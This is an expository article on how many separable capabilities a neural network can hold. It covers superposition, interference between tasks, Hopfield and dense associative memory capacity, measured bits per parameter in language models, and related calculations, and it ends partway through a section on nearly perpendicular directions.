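# How many distinct capabilities can be isolated in one neural network?

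## What does it mean to isolate a capability?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers. One network usually has many abilities. A language model, a network trained to predict text, uses the same numbers to translate French and to explain how viruses replicate. Developers sometimes want to separate these abilities, for instance to give a virology laboratory the full model and the public a version without the virology. The number of abilities that a network of fixed size can keep separate depends on how they share its units and numbers. Researchers have studied this question through the theory of memory, the analysis of trained networks and, more recently, attempts to build language models whose abilities can be switched on and off.

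*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a *capability* as the ability to perform a particular type of task. The term also includes the knowledge the task requires, so virology can count as one capability even though it consists of thousands of facts and many skills.

### Neurons, weights and features

A neural network is made of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, or *parameters*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when the network runs. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the outputs of one layer, its *activations*, are the inputs of the next. Connecting a layer of D neurons to another layer of D neurons takes one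 weight for every pair, or D² weights, so two layers of eight neurons need 64. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons but quadruples the number of weights, and much of the theory of capacity depends on that difference.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which has one axis per neuron. If the features have directions w₁, w₂, … and are present with strengths f₁, f₂, …, then the activations are the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. If a direction lies along one neuron's axis, that neuron alone carries the feature, but a direction can also combine hundreds of neurons. Elhage and colleagues present the idea of features as directions as a hypothesis with good support,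 and they acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

A *circuit* is a small computation, possibly several layers deep, that part of a network carries out.

### Superposition and sparsity

A D-dimensional space can hold at most D mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than D features in that space must let some of their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest possible case: two features in one dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and each is on with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with ReLUs reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features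 are on and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

This depends on p being small, a condition called *sparsity*, in which only a few of the stored features are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the networks began to represent more of them, with some overlap. This result comes from real training, but on synthetic data whose features the experimenters had chosen, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far it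 generalises.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) lists four quantities in increasing order, each far smaller than the next: active features, neurons, features, and possible combinations of active features. With only 100 features and at most two active at a time, there are 5,051 possible combinations.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features (a *polysemantic* neuron) without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that sit on two separate neurons and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, so rotating them back restores the original. Someone looking for separable capabilities one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the two features can't be separated, even though a change of axes separates them perfectly.

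### Three ways to keep capabilities apart

The plainest way is to give each capability its own neurons. A layer then falls into blocks, with no connections from one block to another, and the cost shows up in the weights. Take a square layer of D neurons and cut it into k equal blocks. Each block has D/k neurons and so (D/k)² weights, and all the blocks together have

k × (D/k)² = D²/k.

The blocks use 1/k of the layer's D² possible weights. The rest would connect neurons in different blocks, so they have to be zero. With D = 8 and k = 2, there are two blocks of four neurons with 16 weights each, so 32 of the 64 weights are used. With k = 8, each capability has one neuron and one weight, and 56 of the 64 weights are unused. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from Apollo Research on packing many small networks into a large one, mentions this block layout as the simple solution when the large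 network is wide enough.

Capabilities can also share neurons while each keeps its own weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out that the weights do the computing, while neurons can act as "wires" that carry signals for more than one function. In the layer of eight neurons, two capabilities could split all 64 weights, with 32 each, twice as many as the blocks allow. To test whether trained networks do this, Csordás and colleagues froze a trained network and learned a *mask* for each function, which marks every weight as kept or dropped. One of their networks had learned to add and to multiply two-digit numbers (modulo 100) through the same input and output neurons. Its two masks shared many weights near the input and the output, and fewer in the hidden layers between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

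The remaining way to fit capabilities together is to let their masks overlap much more freely than this. A weight or neuron then belongs to several subsets, and the subset as a whole distinguishes one capability from another. Sixty-four weights have 2⁶⁴ possible masks, though hardly any of them would pick out something useful. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which corrects errors in the mathematics of the earlier post, uses overlapping subsets of neurons. Its large network has D neurons per layer and has to hold T circuits of d neurons each, where T × d is greater than D, so the circuits cannot all have their own private neurons. The construction assigns each circuit neuron to a small group of network neurons, chosen so that no two circuits' groups share more than one network neuron.

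### How capabilities disturb one another

*Interference* is the error that one stored item or function causes in another because they share neurons or weights. It can arise when the network runs, during training, or when someone removes a capability, and preventing it at one of these times doesn't guarantee that it won't arise at the others.

Noise while the network runs comes straight from overlapping directions. To read feature i, a later layer multiplies the activations h by a readout direction vᵢ, and the result has two parts:

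vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ.

The first part is the signal. The sum is cross-talk from the other features, and any feature that is off adds nothing to it because fⱼ = 0. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses "interference" for any two feature directions whose inner product is not zero, whether or not the features are active. Such an overlap can be harmless. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, so each pair has an inner product of −½. When one feature is active, the other two readouts are negative and the ReLUs set them to zero, so the recovery is exact. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

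Damage during training is different because it can affect two tasks that never occur on the same input. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on new material, changes the same parameters that hold the old knowledge, and *CRAFT* (2026) treats the resulting "catastrophic forgetting" as inherent in the method. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a Qwen3 model trained on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, dropped 32.5 percentage points to 44.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing the training examples more carefully cut the drop to 2.5 points, so the two subjects alone did not determine the size of the damage.

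*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) traces the conflict to individual parameters. Each parameter has one gradient for the old material and another for the new, which measure how the error on that material changes as the parameter changes. If the product of the two gradients is negative, a step that reduces error on the new material increases it on the old. Between 50% and 75% of the parameters in the language models it examined conflicted in this way. Updates to the others reduced error on the old material, but generally not by enough to offset the increase.

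Collateral damage is harm to one capability caused by removing another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured it in recurrent networks (networks that carry a state from one time step to the next) trained on eleven simple cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh nonlinearity, knocking out the neurons more associated with one task harmed the other so much that the index of selective damage was 0.00. When they rotated the activation space of the same networks and knocked out a set of directions instead of a set of neurons, the index rose to 0.37. It rose to 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear change of axes.

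These kinds of damage correspond only partly to the kinds of separation. Blocks of separate neurons prevent all of them, provided that the blocks stay separate in every layer. Separate weights between shared neurons protect against forgetting because, as Csordás and colleagues note, changing the weights of one function then leaves those of the other unchanged. But the shared neurons still pick up noise if both functions run at once. With overlapping masks, applying one mask at a time prevents this noise. But if two masks share a weight, retraining or deleting it for one task also alters the other.

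### What a capacity result counts

*Capacity* is the largest number of items, or of bits, that a network of a given size can hold at a stated level of error. What counts as an item differs between results.

| Item counted | What one of them is | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | A memory that the network can restore from a damaged copy | Whether the network can do anything else with it |
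| Bits | The information in one yes-or-no choice | How the information divides into skills |
| Features | A property of the input, readable from the activations | Whether later layers can compute with it |
| Functions | An output computed from inputs, such as "both features are on" | Whether accuracy survives several layers in a row |
| Circuits | A small computation, often several layers deep | Whether training would ever produce it |
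| Tasks | A problem on which the network reaches a stated accuracy | How much machinery the tasks have in common |
| Modules | A set of neurons or weights reserved for one capability | Whether the capability stays inside its set |
| On/off settings | One combination of switch positions | Whether each combination works as intended |

The item can even be a whole model. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of parameters and retrieved them one by one.

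A bound on one row does not carry over to another. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width D, while the number of circuits it can run grows only with D². Noise limits circuits more because a stored feature only needs to be readable once, while a circuit's errors become part of the next layer's input. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives lower bounds on the neurons and parameters needed to compute a set of features, but storing those features can take fewer.

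Two bounds on the same item can also differ and both be correct. Shi and colleagues, who distinguish seven quantities all called capacity, give the example of reading back any combination of k active features. A single fixed linear readout needs a layer whose width grows roughly with k². A slower decoder, which searches for the sparsest set of features that explains the activations, needs a width that grows roughly with k.

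A *gate* is a switch that makes one capability available or unavailable. A network with k independent gates has 2ᵏ settings, so twenty gates give 1,048,576 settings but control only twenty capabilities. A network might also run a million circuits in superposition and have no capability that anyone could remove cleanly.

The kind of evidence matters as much as the item. A theorem can rule something out for every network of a given size. A construction by hand, such as the packing of T circuits, shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Circuits in Superposition* acknowledges that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the right way to encourage training to find them. Measurements on trained networks record only what one training method reached, and a better method might reach more.

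### The test of isolation

Neuroscientists have long used *double dissociation* to test whether two brain functions rely on separate machinery. Damage to one region must impair only the first function, and damage to another must impair only the second. Saha and colleagues apply this standard to artificial networks. Capabilities A and B are isolated from each other if an operator can switch off either one without changing the other's performance. To test k capabilities, the operator switches off each one separately and measures the performance of all k each time. In the resulting k × k table, the diagonal entries, which show how each capability performs when it is the one switched off, should fall, and the other entries should stay the same.

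If removing part of a network makes capability A collapse but leaves capability B intact, that result alone is weak evidence that A has been isolated. A may be the harder task, and so the first to fail under any damage.

Csordás and colleagues ran the test in both directions by inverting their masks, which removes exactly the weights that a function needs. Their network performed two separate additions. Removing the weights for the first addition cut its accuracy from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second was still 94%. With the weights for the second removed, accuracy was 92% on the first and 21% on the second. This was a favourable case because each addition had its own input and output neurons, and inverting a mask gives a clear result only when the two functions share no weights.

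A language model also has a *shared core*, the part of the network that stays active whatever the gates are set to. If removing a capability makes the model worse at everything, that capability has not been isolated. Roland and colleagues, who add a removable module to the network for each capability, therefore separately score general ability, the capabilities left on and those switched off. They then fine-tune the reduced model on 512 text sequences from the missing field and measure again to see whether the capability comes back quickly, which would mean it was only hidden.

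There is no agreed threshold for how far the diagonal must fall or how much the other entries may change, so a count of isolated capabilities means little unless both numbers are reported with it. Switching off one gate at a time also doesn't establish that gates work in combination, because with twenty gates it tests only twenty of the roughly one million possible settings.

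## How much can a fixed set of weights store?

Memories are the simplest items to count. An *associative memory* is a network that returns a complete stored pattern when given part of it or a damaged copy. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) uses the example of a scientific citation, where supplying one author and the year should retrieve the whole reference. Hopfield's network stores all its memories in one set of weights, so each memory interferes with the others. A short calculation gives the size of the interference.

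### Interference in the Hopfield network

The network has N neurons, each connected to every other. A neuron is in state +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of N such values. Hopfield mostly used the states 1 and 0, but he noted that ±1 doubles the amount stored at a given accuracy, and later theory uses ±1. There are P patterns, and xᵢ(a) is the value of neuron i in pattern a. The values come from fair coin flips, so patterns resemble each other only by chance.

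The storage rule sets the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) [xᵢ(1)xⱼ(1) + xᵢ(2)xⱼ(2) + … + xᵢ(P)xⱼ(P)]

and gives no neuron a connection to itself. A pattern in which the two neurons agree adds 1/N to their weight. A pattern in which they disagree subtracts 1/N.

Recall starts from a cue, such as a damaged copy of a pattern. The neurons take the values of the cue and then update one at a time, in random order. Neuron i adds up its weighted inputs, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the current state of neuron j. Its state becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if hᵢ is negative. Hopfield showed that these updates never increase a quantity he called the *energy* if the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i. The network therefore settles into a stable state, and it has recalled a pattern if that state is the pattern or very close to it.

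If the network stores a single pattern and the neurons are already set to it, every term in hᵢ equals xᵢ(1)/N, and the total is xᵢ(1) × (N−1)/N. This has the right sign at every neuron, so the pattern does not change. If 10% of the neurons in the cue are wrong, 10% of the terms change sign and the total shrinks to about 0.8 xᵢ(1). The sign is still right, so one round of updates repairs the cue.

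With P stored patterns, and the neurons set to pattern 1, the input to neuron i has two parts:

hᵢ = ((N−1)/N) xᵢ(1) + (1/N) Σ xᵢ(a)xⱼ(a)xⱼ(1).

The first part is the signal, which is almost exactly xᵢ(1). The second is crosstalk. Its sum runs over the other patterns (a = 2 to P) and the other neurons (j ≠ i), so it has (P−1)(N−1) terms. Each term is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and no two of them are correlated, so their variances add up to (P−1)(N−1). Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves about P/N. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of √(P/N), against a signal of size 1. A neuron flips to the wrong state when the noise opposes the signal and exceeds 1. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the normal distribution gives these values:

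| Patterns | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that a given neuron flips | Expected wrong neurons, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.0004% | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 138 | 0.37 | 0.36% | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 13 |

The table covers only the first round of updates. Neurons that flip give wrong inputs to all the others, which can cause more flips. *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) finds where this process ends by treating the network as a magnet with disordered interactions and calculating its resting states for very large N. Up to P ≈ 0.138N, there is a resting state close to each stored pattern. At that limit, about 1.5% of the neurons in the resting state are wrong. A network of 1,000 neurons can thus hold about 138 patterns and return each with about 15 errors,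 roughly four times as many as after the first round.

Just above 0.138N patterns, the resting states near the stored patterns all vanish together. If a network of 1,000 neurons stores 200 patterns and starts on one of them, about 987 neurons are still right after the first round, but the errors then multiply until the network settles in a state that resembles none of the patterns. Amit and colleagues calculated the limit using the replica method, a technique from physics that is not a rigorous proof, and they note that the true limit may be slightly higher. Hopfield's own simulations gave similar results. In a network of 100 neurons, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half led to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states.

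Hopfield reports that exceeding a network's capacity makes all its memories irretrievable, not just the newest. This happens because every memory adds to the same noise. He fixed this by limiting each weight to a range, such as −3 to +3, and ignoring any change that would push it outside that range. The network then keeps recent memories and gradually loses old ones.

### Exact recall, better weights and sparse patterns

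The 0.138N limit depends on a particular storage rule, dense random patterns and a tolerance for small errors.

Suppose the network must return patterns without a single error. Each of the N neurons flips with a probability of roughly e^(−N/2P), so the expected number of errors stays below one only if N × e^(−N/2P) is less than 1. This gives P < N/(2 ln N), or 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Amit and colleagues attribute this limit to Weisbuch and to Posner. *The Capacity of the Hopfield Associative Memory* (McEliece, Posner and colleagues, 1987) also treats the stricter requirement that all P patterns be free of errors at once. There are then P × N chances of an error instead of N, which halves the limit to N/(4 ln N), or 36 patterns. As N grows, the number of patterns the network can recall exactly becomes a smaller fraction of its 0.138N limit, although the share of wrong neurons stays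 small at any fixed P/N below 0.138.

The storage rule itself is also far from the best one. Gardner (1988), in *The space of interactions in neural network models*, asked how many patterns the best possible weights could hold. Each neuron then has its own problem to solve: find N weights such that the weighted sum has the required sign for all P patterns. Cover had counted the solutions in 1965. A threshold neuron with N inputs can produce

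2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

of the 2ᴾ ways of assigning +1 or −1 to P patterns in general position, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. At P = 2N this is exactly half of them. The change around that point is sharp. With 1,000 inputs, a random assignment of 1,900 patterns has a solution about 99% of the time, and one of 2,100 patterns less than 2% of the time. Gardner obtained the same limit of 2N from the volume of weight space that still satisfies all the patterns, which shrinks to nothing as P approaches 2N. Since each pattern asks the neuron for one bit, the limit amounts to 2 bits per weight. It comes at the price of robustness, because the patterns are then only just stable and the network may not repair a damaged cue. If the sum must clear zero by some margin, fewer patterns fit.

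Sparse patterns, in which most neurons are off, raise the count in a different way. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) described a memory that stores pairs of such patterns using weights that are either off or on. It has N input and N output neurons, and each pattern has k active neurons. Storing a pair switches on the k² weights that connect active inputs to active outputs, and weights that are already on stay on. After P pairs, the share of weights still off is about e^(−Pk²/N²). Recall activates every output neuron whose weights from all k active inputs are on. If half the weights are on, a neuron that should stay off is activated by mistake with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

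For N = 1,000 and k = 10, half the weights are on after about 6,900 pairs, and each recall then switches on about one wrong neuron. The sparse memory therefore stores 50 times as many patterns as the Hopfield rule, which stores 138. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000, so each sparse pattern contains only 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for a pattern of coin flips. In bits, the sparse memory holds about four times as much as the Hopfield network, using twice as many weights. As N grows, with k growing as log₂N, the storage approaches ln 2, or 0.69 bits per weight.

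### Dense associative memories

Some associative memories hold a number of patterns that grows as N², N³ or even exponentially in N, which seems to exceed all these limits. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) obtains such growth by changing the energy. In the original network, the energy depends on the square of the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern, which is the sum of xᵢ(a)sᵢ over all neurons. The overlap with the correct pattern is N, while the overlap with any other is only about √N. Raising the overlaps to a higher power n widens this gap. The signal at a neuron then grows as Nⁿ⁻¹, and the noise from P patterns grows as √P × N^((n−1)/2). The noise becomes comparable to the signal when P is of the order of Nⁿ⁻¹, which is N for the original network (n = 2) and N² for n = 3.

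An energy with cubes multiplies the states of three neurons at a time, so the network needs a weight for every triple of neurons instead of every pair. With 1,000 neurons, that is 166 million weights rather than 499,500. The full calculation for n = 3 includes an extra factor of 3 in the noise variance, so at the noise level where the original network holds 138 patterns, the cubic one holds about 46,000. Both networks store about 0.28 bits per weight.

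| Memory with 1,000 neurons | Patterns | Bits in each | Weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield rule, about 1.5% errors | 138 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.28 |
| Hopfield rule, exact recall | 72 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.14 |
| Best possible weights | 2,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 2 |
| Sparse pairs with on/off weights | 6,900 | 78 | 1,000,000 | 0.54 |
| Dense memory with cubes | 46,000 | 1,000 | 166 million | 0.28 |

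These figures ignore the small loss of information from recall errors. The number of patterns varies by a factor of more than 600, while the number of bits per weight varies by a factor of 14.

A dense memory can also store its patterns explicitly, with one hidden neuron per pattern and the pattern itself as that neuron's N incoming weights. This takes P × N weights, so the network contains a list of its memories, and the steep energy function only selects the closest entry. *Exponential capacity of dense associative memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2024) studies versions whose energy uses an exponential instead of a power. The number of patterns can then grow exponentially with N, but so does the number of weights. A network of 100 visible neurons with 2⁵⁰ random patterns, about 10¹⁵, would need around 10¹⁷ stored signs.

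*Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* reports exponential storage without any such list, in networks with ordinary pairwise weights. The networks are trained by gradient descent on an objective called probability flow, and they reach exponential storage even when trained on a vanishingly small share of the patterns. A network can recall patterns it was not trained on only if the patterns follow a common rule, so the weights need to contain only that rule. A set of weights with B bits in total can take at most 2ᴮ different values, so it cannot store arbitrary random patterns that total more than B bits.

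### Weight matrices as memories in transformers

*Transformers*, the networks behind current language models, contain no Hopfield networks of the original kind, but their weight matrices can store facts in much the same way. A transformer represents each *token* (a word or a piece of a word) by a list of d numbers, its *embedding*. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, take N input tokens with embeddings e₁, …, e_N and assign to each input x an answer f(x) with its own vector u. They store all the associations in one matrix, as a sum of products:

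W = u_f(1) e₁ᵀ + u_f(2) e₂ᵀ + … + u_f(N) e_Nᵀ.

Each product is a d × d matrix that pairs one key, the embedding, with one value, the answer's vector. To look up x, we multiply W by eₓ and choose, from all possible answers, the one whose vector best matches the result.

The calculation follows the same steps as for the Hopfield network. If all the vectors are random and of length 1, the correct answer scores about 1. Every other stored pair adds noise equal to the product of two inner products, one between keys and one between values. An inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has variance 1/d, so the noise has variance 1/d² for each pair and N/d² for N pairs. If d = 1,000, the matrix has a million weights. With 20,000 associations stored, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the correct answer scores about seven standard deviations above a typical wrong one. If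 the keys had to be at right angles to one another, the matrix could hold only 1,000 associations.

The matrix can store far more associations than a Hopfield network can store patterns because it only has to bring its output closer to the right answer than to any other answer on a fixed list, while a Hopfield network must restore every component of a pattern. But each association holds less information, since it only identifies one answer from the list. With 20,000 answers, that is about 14 bits per association, or 0.29 bits per weight, which is close to the Hopfield figure.

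Nichani and colleagues prove that a suitable W exists when d² exceeds N by a factor that grows only as a power of log N, provided that no two inputs share an answer. Shared answers can cut the capacity to as little as d, because the noise from all the inputs with the same answer points in the same direction. They prove a similar result for an *MLP*, the part of a transformer layer that consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. An MLP with m hidden neurons can hold about m × d associations, up to logarithmic factors, even when inputs share answers. Their construction works like a dense memory with a power k, but a higher k requires a wider hidden layer, with m growing roughly as dᵏ, so the storage stays proportional to the number of weights.

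A counting argument gives the matching upper limit. Random associations from N inputs to M possible answers contain N log₂M bits, so a model that reproduces them all needs at least that many bits in its weights. Other constructions store N labels with only about √N parameters, but each parameter needs about √N bits of precision, so the total is still about N bits. Parameter counts are therefore comparable only between networks whose parameters have similar precision.

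These theorems use hand-chosen weights, although one step of gradient descent on a simple loss also produces the single-matrix construction. Nichani and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on synthetic facts. Each prompt hid a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and the model had to output the answer. For each model size, they searched for the largest set of facts on which the model reached 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the number of parameters, over a wide range of model shapes. The models could store facts in the MLP or in the *attention* layer, which moves information between tokens, and more weights in one could make up for fewer in the other.

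Subtracting one product u_f(x)eₓᵀ from the sum W removes one association and leaves the rest in place, with slightly less noise. Anyone who knew all the keys and values could therefore delete any of the 20,000 facts separately, even though no single weight belongs to any one fact. But a trained language model does not come with a list of its keys and values, and a capability such as virology would consist of a great many entries on that list.

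### Two bits or three and a half

Theory of this kind shows how storage grows with the number of weights, but its logarithmic factors leave it unclear how much a real language model stores per weight. Researchers have therefore measured this by training models on data whose information content they know exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of fictional people. Each person has a name, drawn from 160 million possibilities, and six randomly chosen attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender). One person's attributes contain 47.6 bits. Sentence templates turn these details into English text, with new wording each time the person appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li measure how much a trained model has learned from the probabilities it assigns to the names and attribute values, ignoring the rest of the text. A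 model that has learned nothing spreads its probability over all possible values, while one that has learned a person's university puts nearly all of it on the right answer. The difference, added up over all the people, is the number of bits learned.

Models in the style of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, stored about 2 bits per parameter at their peak after 1,000 *exposures* to each fact during training. None exceeded 2.3 bits. A model with 100 million parameters could thus hold close to 3.8 million biographies. Changing the depth or width hardly affected capacity, and even models without any MLPs came close to the same figure. After fine-tuning, the models could also use the stored facts to answer questions.

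The amount of training mattered more. After only 100 exposures, capacity was 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact came up 100 times, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer's MLP into parts, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. With 32 experts and 8.8% of the parameters in use at a time, capacity fell by a factor of 1.3. Dividing a network into parts therefore need not reduce storage much, although training had not reserved these parts for particular subjects.

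In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore contains 11 bits and a sequence 704 bits, and nothing about one sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can compress a sequence to 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. As the datasets grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the model's capacity. For GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equal to about 35,700 complete sequences.

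The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight measure different things. A biography model also has to learn English sentence patterns, which take up weights but do not count as knowledge, and it has to recover each fact from many wordings, whereas a random sequence is the same every time. The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues ran a million steps with 2,048 sequences each, so each sequence in a dataset of 100,000 would appear about 20,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. No experiment has varied these factors separately to find how much of the gap each explains. Both figures are also lower bounds on what the weights could hold. Gardner's limit is also 2 bits per weight, but it applies to a single neuron with the best possible weights, so it does not confirm the biography figure.

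A parameter appears to store far fewer bits than it occupies in memory. Morris and colleagues trained most of their models with 16-bit numbers, and moving to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of finished models. Rounding to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Measurements from 2026

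Measurements from 2026 support the rule that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but they also show that the number of bits stored per parameter depends on the task, where the weights are in the network and how training proceeds. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the established range and estimates the undisclosed sizes of closed models from how many facts they can reproduce. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), very small transformers memorising random labels stored only 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure that Morris and colleagues found. Capacity still rose almost linearly with model size.

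Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much can be stored in weights added to a finished model. A *LoRA adapter* leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Training changes only the thin matrices. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so it is a removable module. Tan and colleagues used the same random sequences as Morris and colleagues. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.95 bits per parameter when all its weights were trained, in line with the earlier result. Adapters on that model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits for each of their own parameters. The largest adapter, with 197,000 parameters, stored about 670,000 bits.

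An adapter's position had a large effect on how much it stored. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the MLPs stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention layers stored 2.03. The original model's knowledge made almost no difference. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored as much as one on a trained model, once Tan and colleagues let training adjust a single number that scales the model's outputs. They also measured the same models at several points in training. When they trained all the weights, the measured capacity rose from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Some of the disagreement between published constants could therefore come from training that stopped early.

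Hopfield tested coarse weights in 1982 by keeping only the sign of each weight in a network of 100 neurons. The network then stored at most about 1,250 bits in some 5,000 one-bit weights, or 0.25 bits per weight. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) repeated the biography test on models trained with very coarse weights from the start. In the coarsest models, most of the network's weights are *ternary*, meaning they have only three possible values, so each of those weights can hold at most log₂3, or about 1.58, bits. The ternary models had 36% of the capacity of same-sized models that used 16-bit numbers at 2.5 million parameters, and only 6% at 50 million.

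A limit on what ternary weights can represent would not cause that decline, because each model had the same number of facts per parameter to learn. The ternary models had acquired more knowledge earlier in training and then lost it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the loss to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Models with 25 million parameters collapsed when the rate stayed between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for a few hundred exposures. Keeping the rate high and lowering it only in the last tenth of training raised the capacity of ternary models by a factor of 2.7 at 25 million parameters and 4.3 at 50 million.

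The collapse was also much narrower than the capacity figure suggests. In all 11 collapsed models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined token by token, the entire increase in error came from the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. They predicted the name and the day and year of birth as well as before. The capacity formula adds up the errors on all six attributes before converting them into bits, so a very large error on one attribute can remove most of a model's measured capacity even if the model still stores most of its facts.

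### From bits to capabilities

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Dividing that by the size of one capability would give the number of capabilities only if each had a fixed size in bits and shared nothing with the others. Factual knowledge comes closest to meeting these conditions, since knowing one person's birth date doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. A skill such as addition doesn't meet them, because one rule covers an unlimited number of sums. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting passages they had never seen.

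Even for one skill in one network, the amount of information stored can depend on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers in two ways, by imitating correct answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for the right ones. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples.

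## How many functions can one layer compute?

Representing a feature is useful only if later parts of the network can compute with it. The number of features a layer of n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, but the number of new features it can compute from them grows slightly more slowly than n² for the simple logical functions theorists have studied.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

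In a layer of n neurons, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Suppose we set each component of a direction to +1/√n or −1/√n by a coin flip. The inner product of two such directions is an average of n coin flips, each counted as +1 or −1, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−ε²n/2). M directions form about M²/2 pairs, so if M is below e^(ε²n/4), there must be a set of M directions in which no pair overlaps by more than ε. For 1,000 neurons and a maximum overlap of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions. For 2,000 neurons it guarantees about 485 million, because doubling the width squares the bound.

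The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, is a more general result with the same growth. For any M points, there is a linear map into a space of dimension proportional to (log M)/ε² that changes the distance between any two of them by at most a fraction ε.

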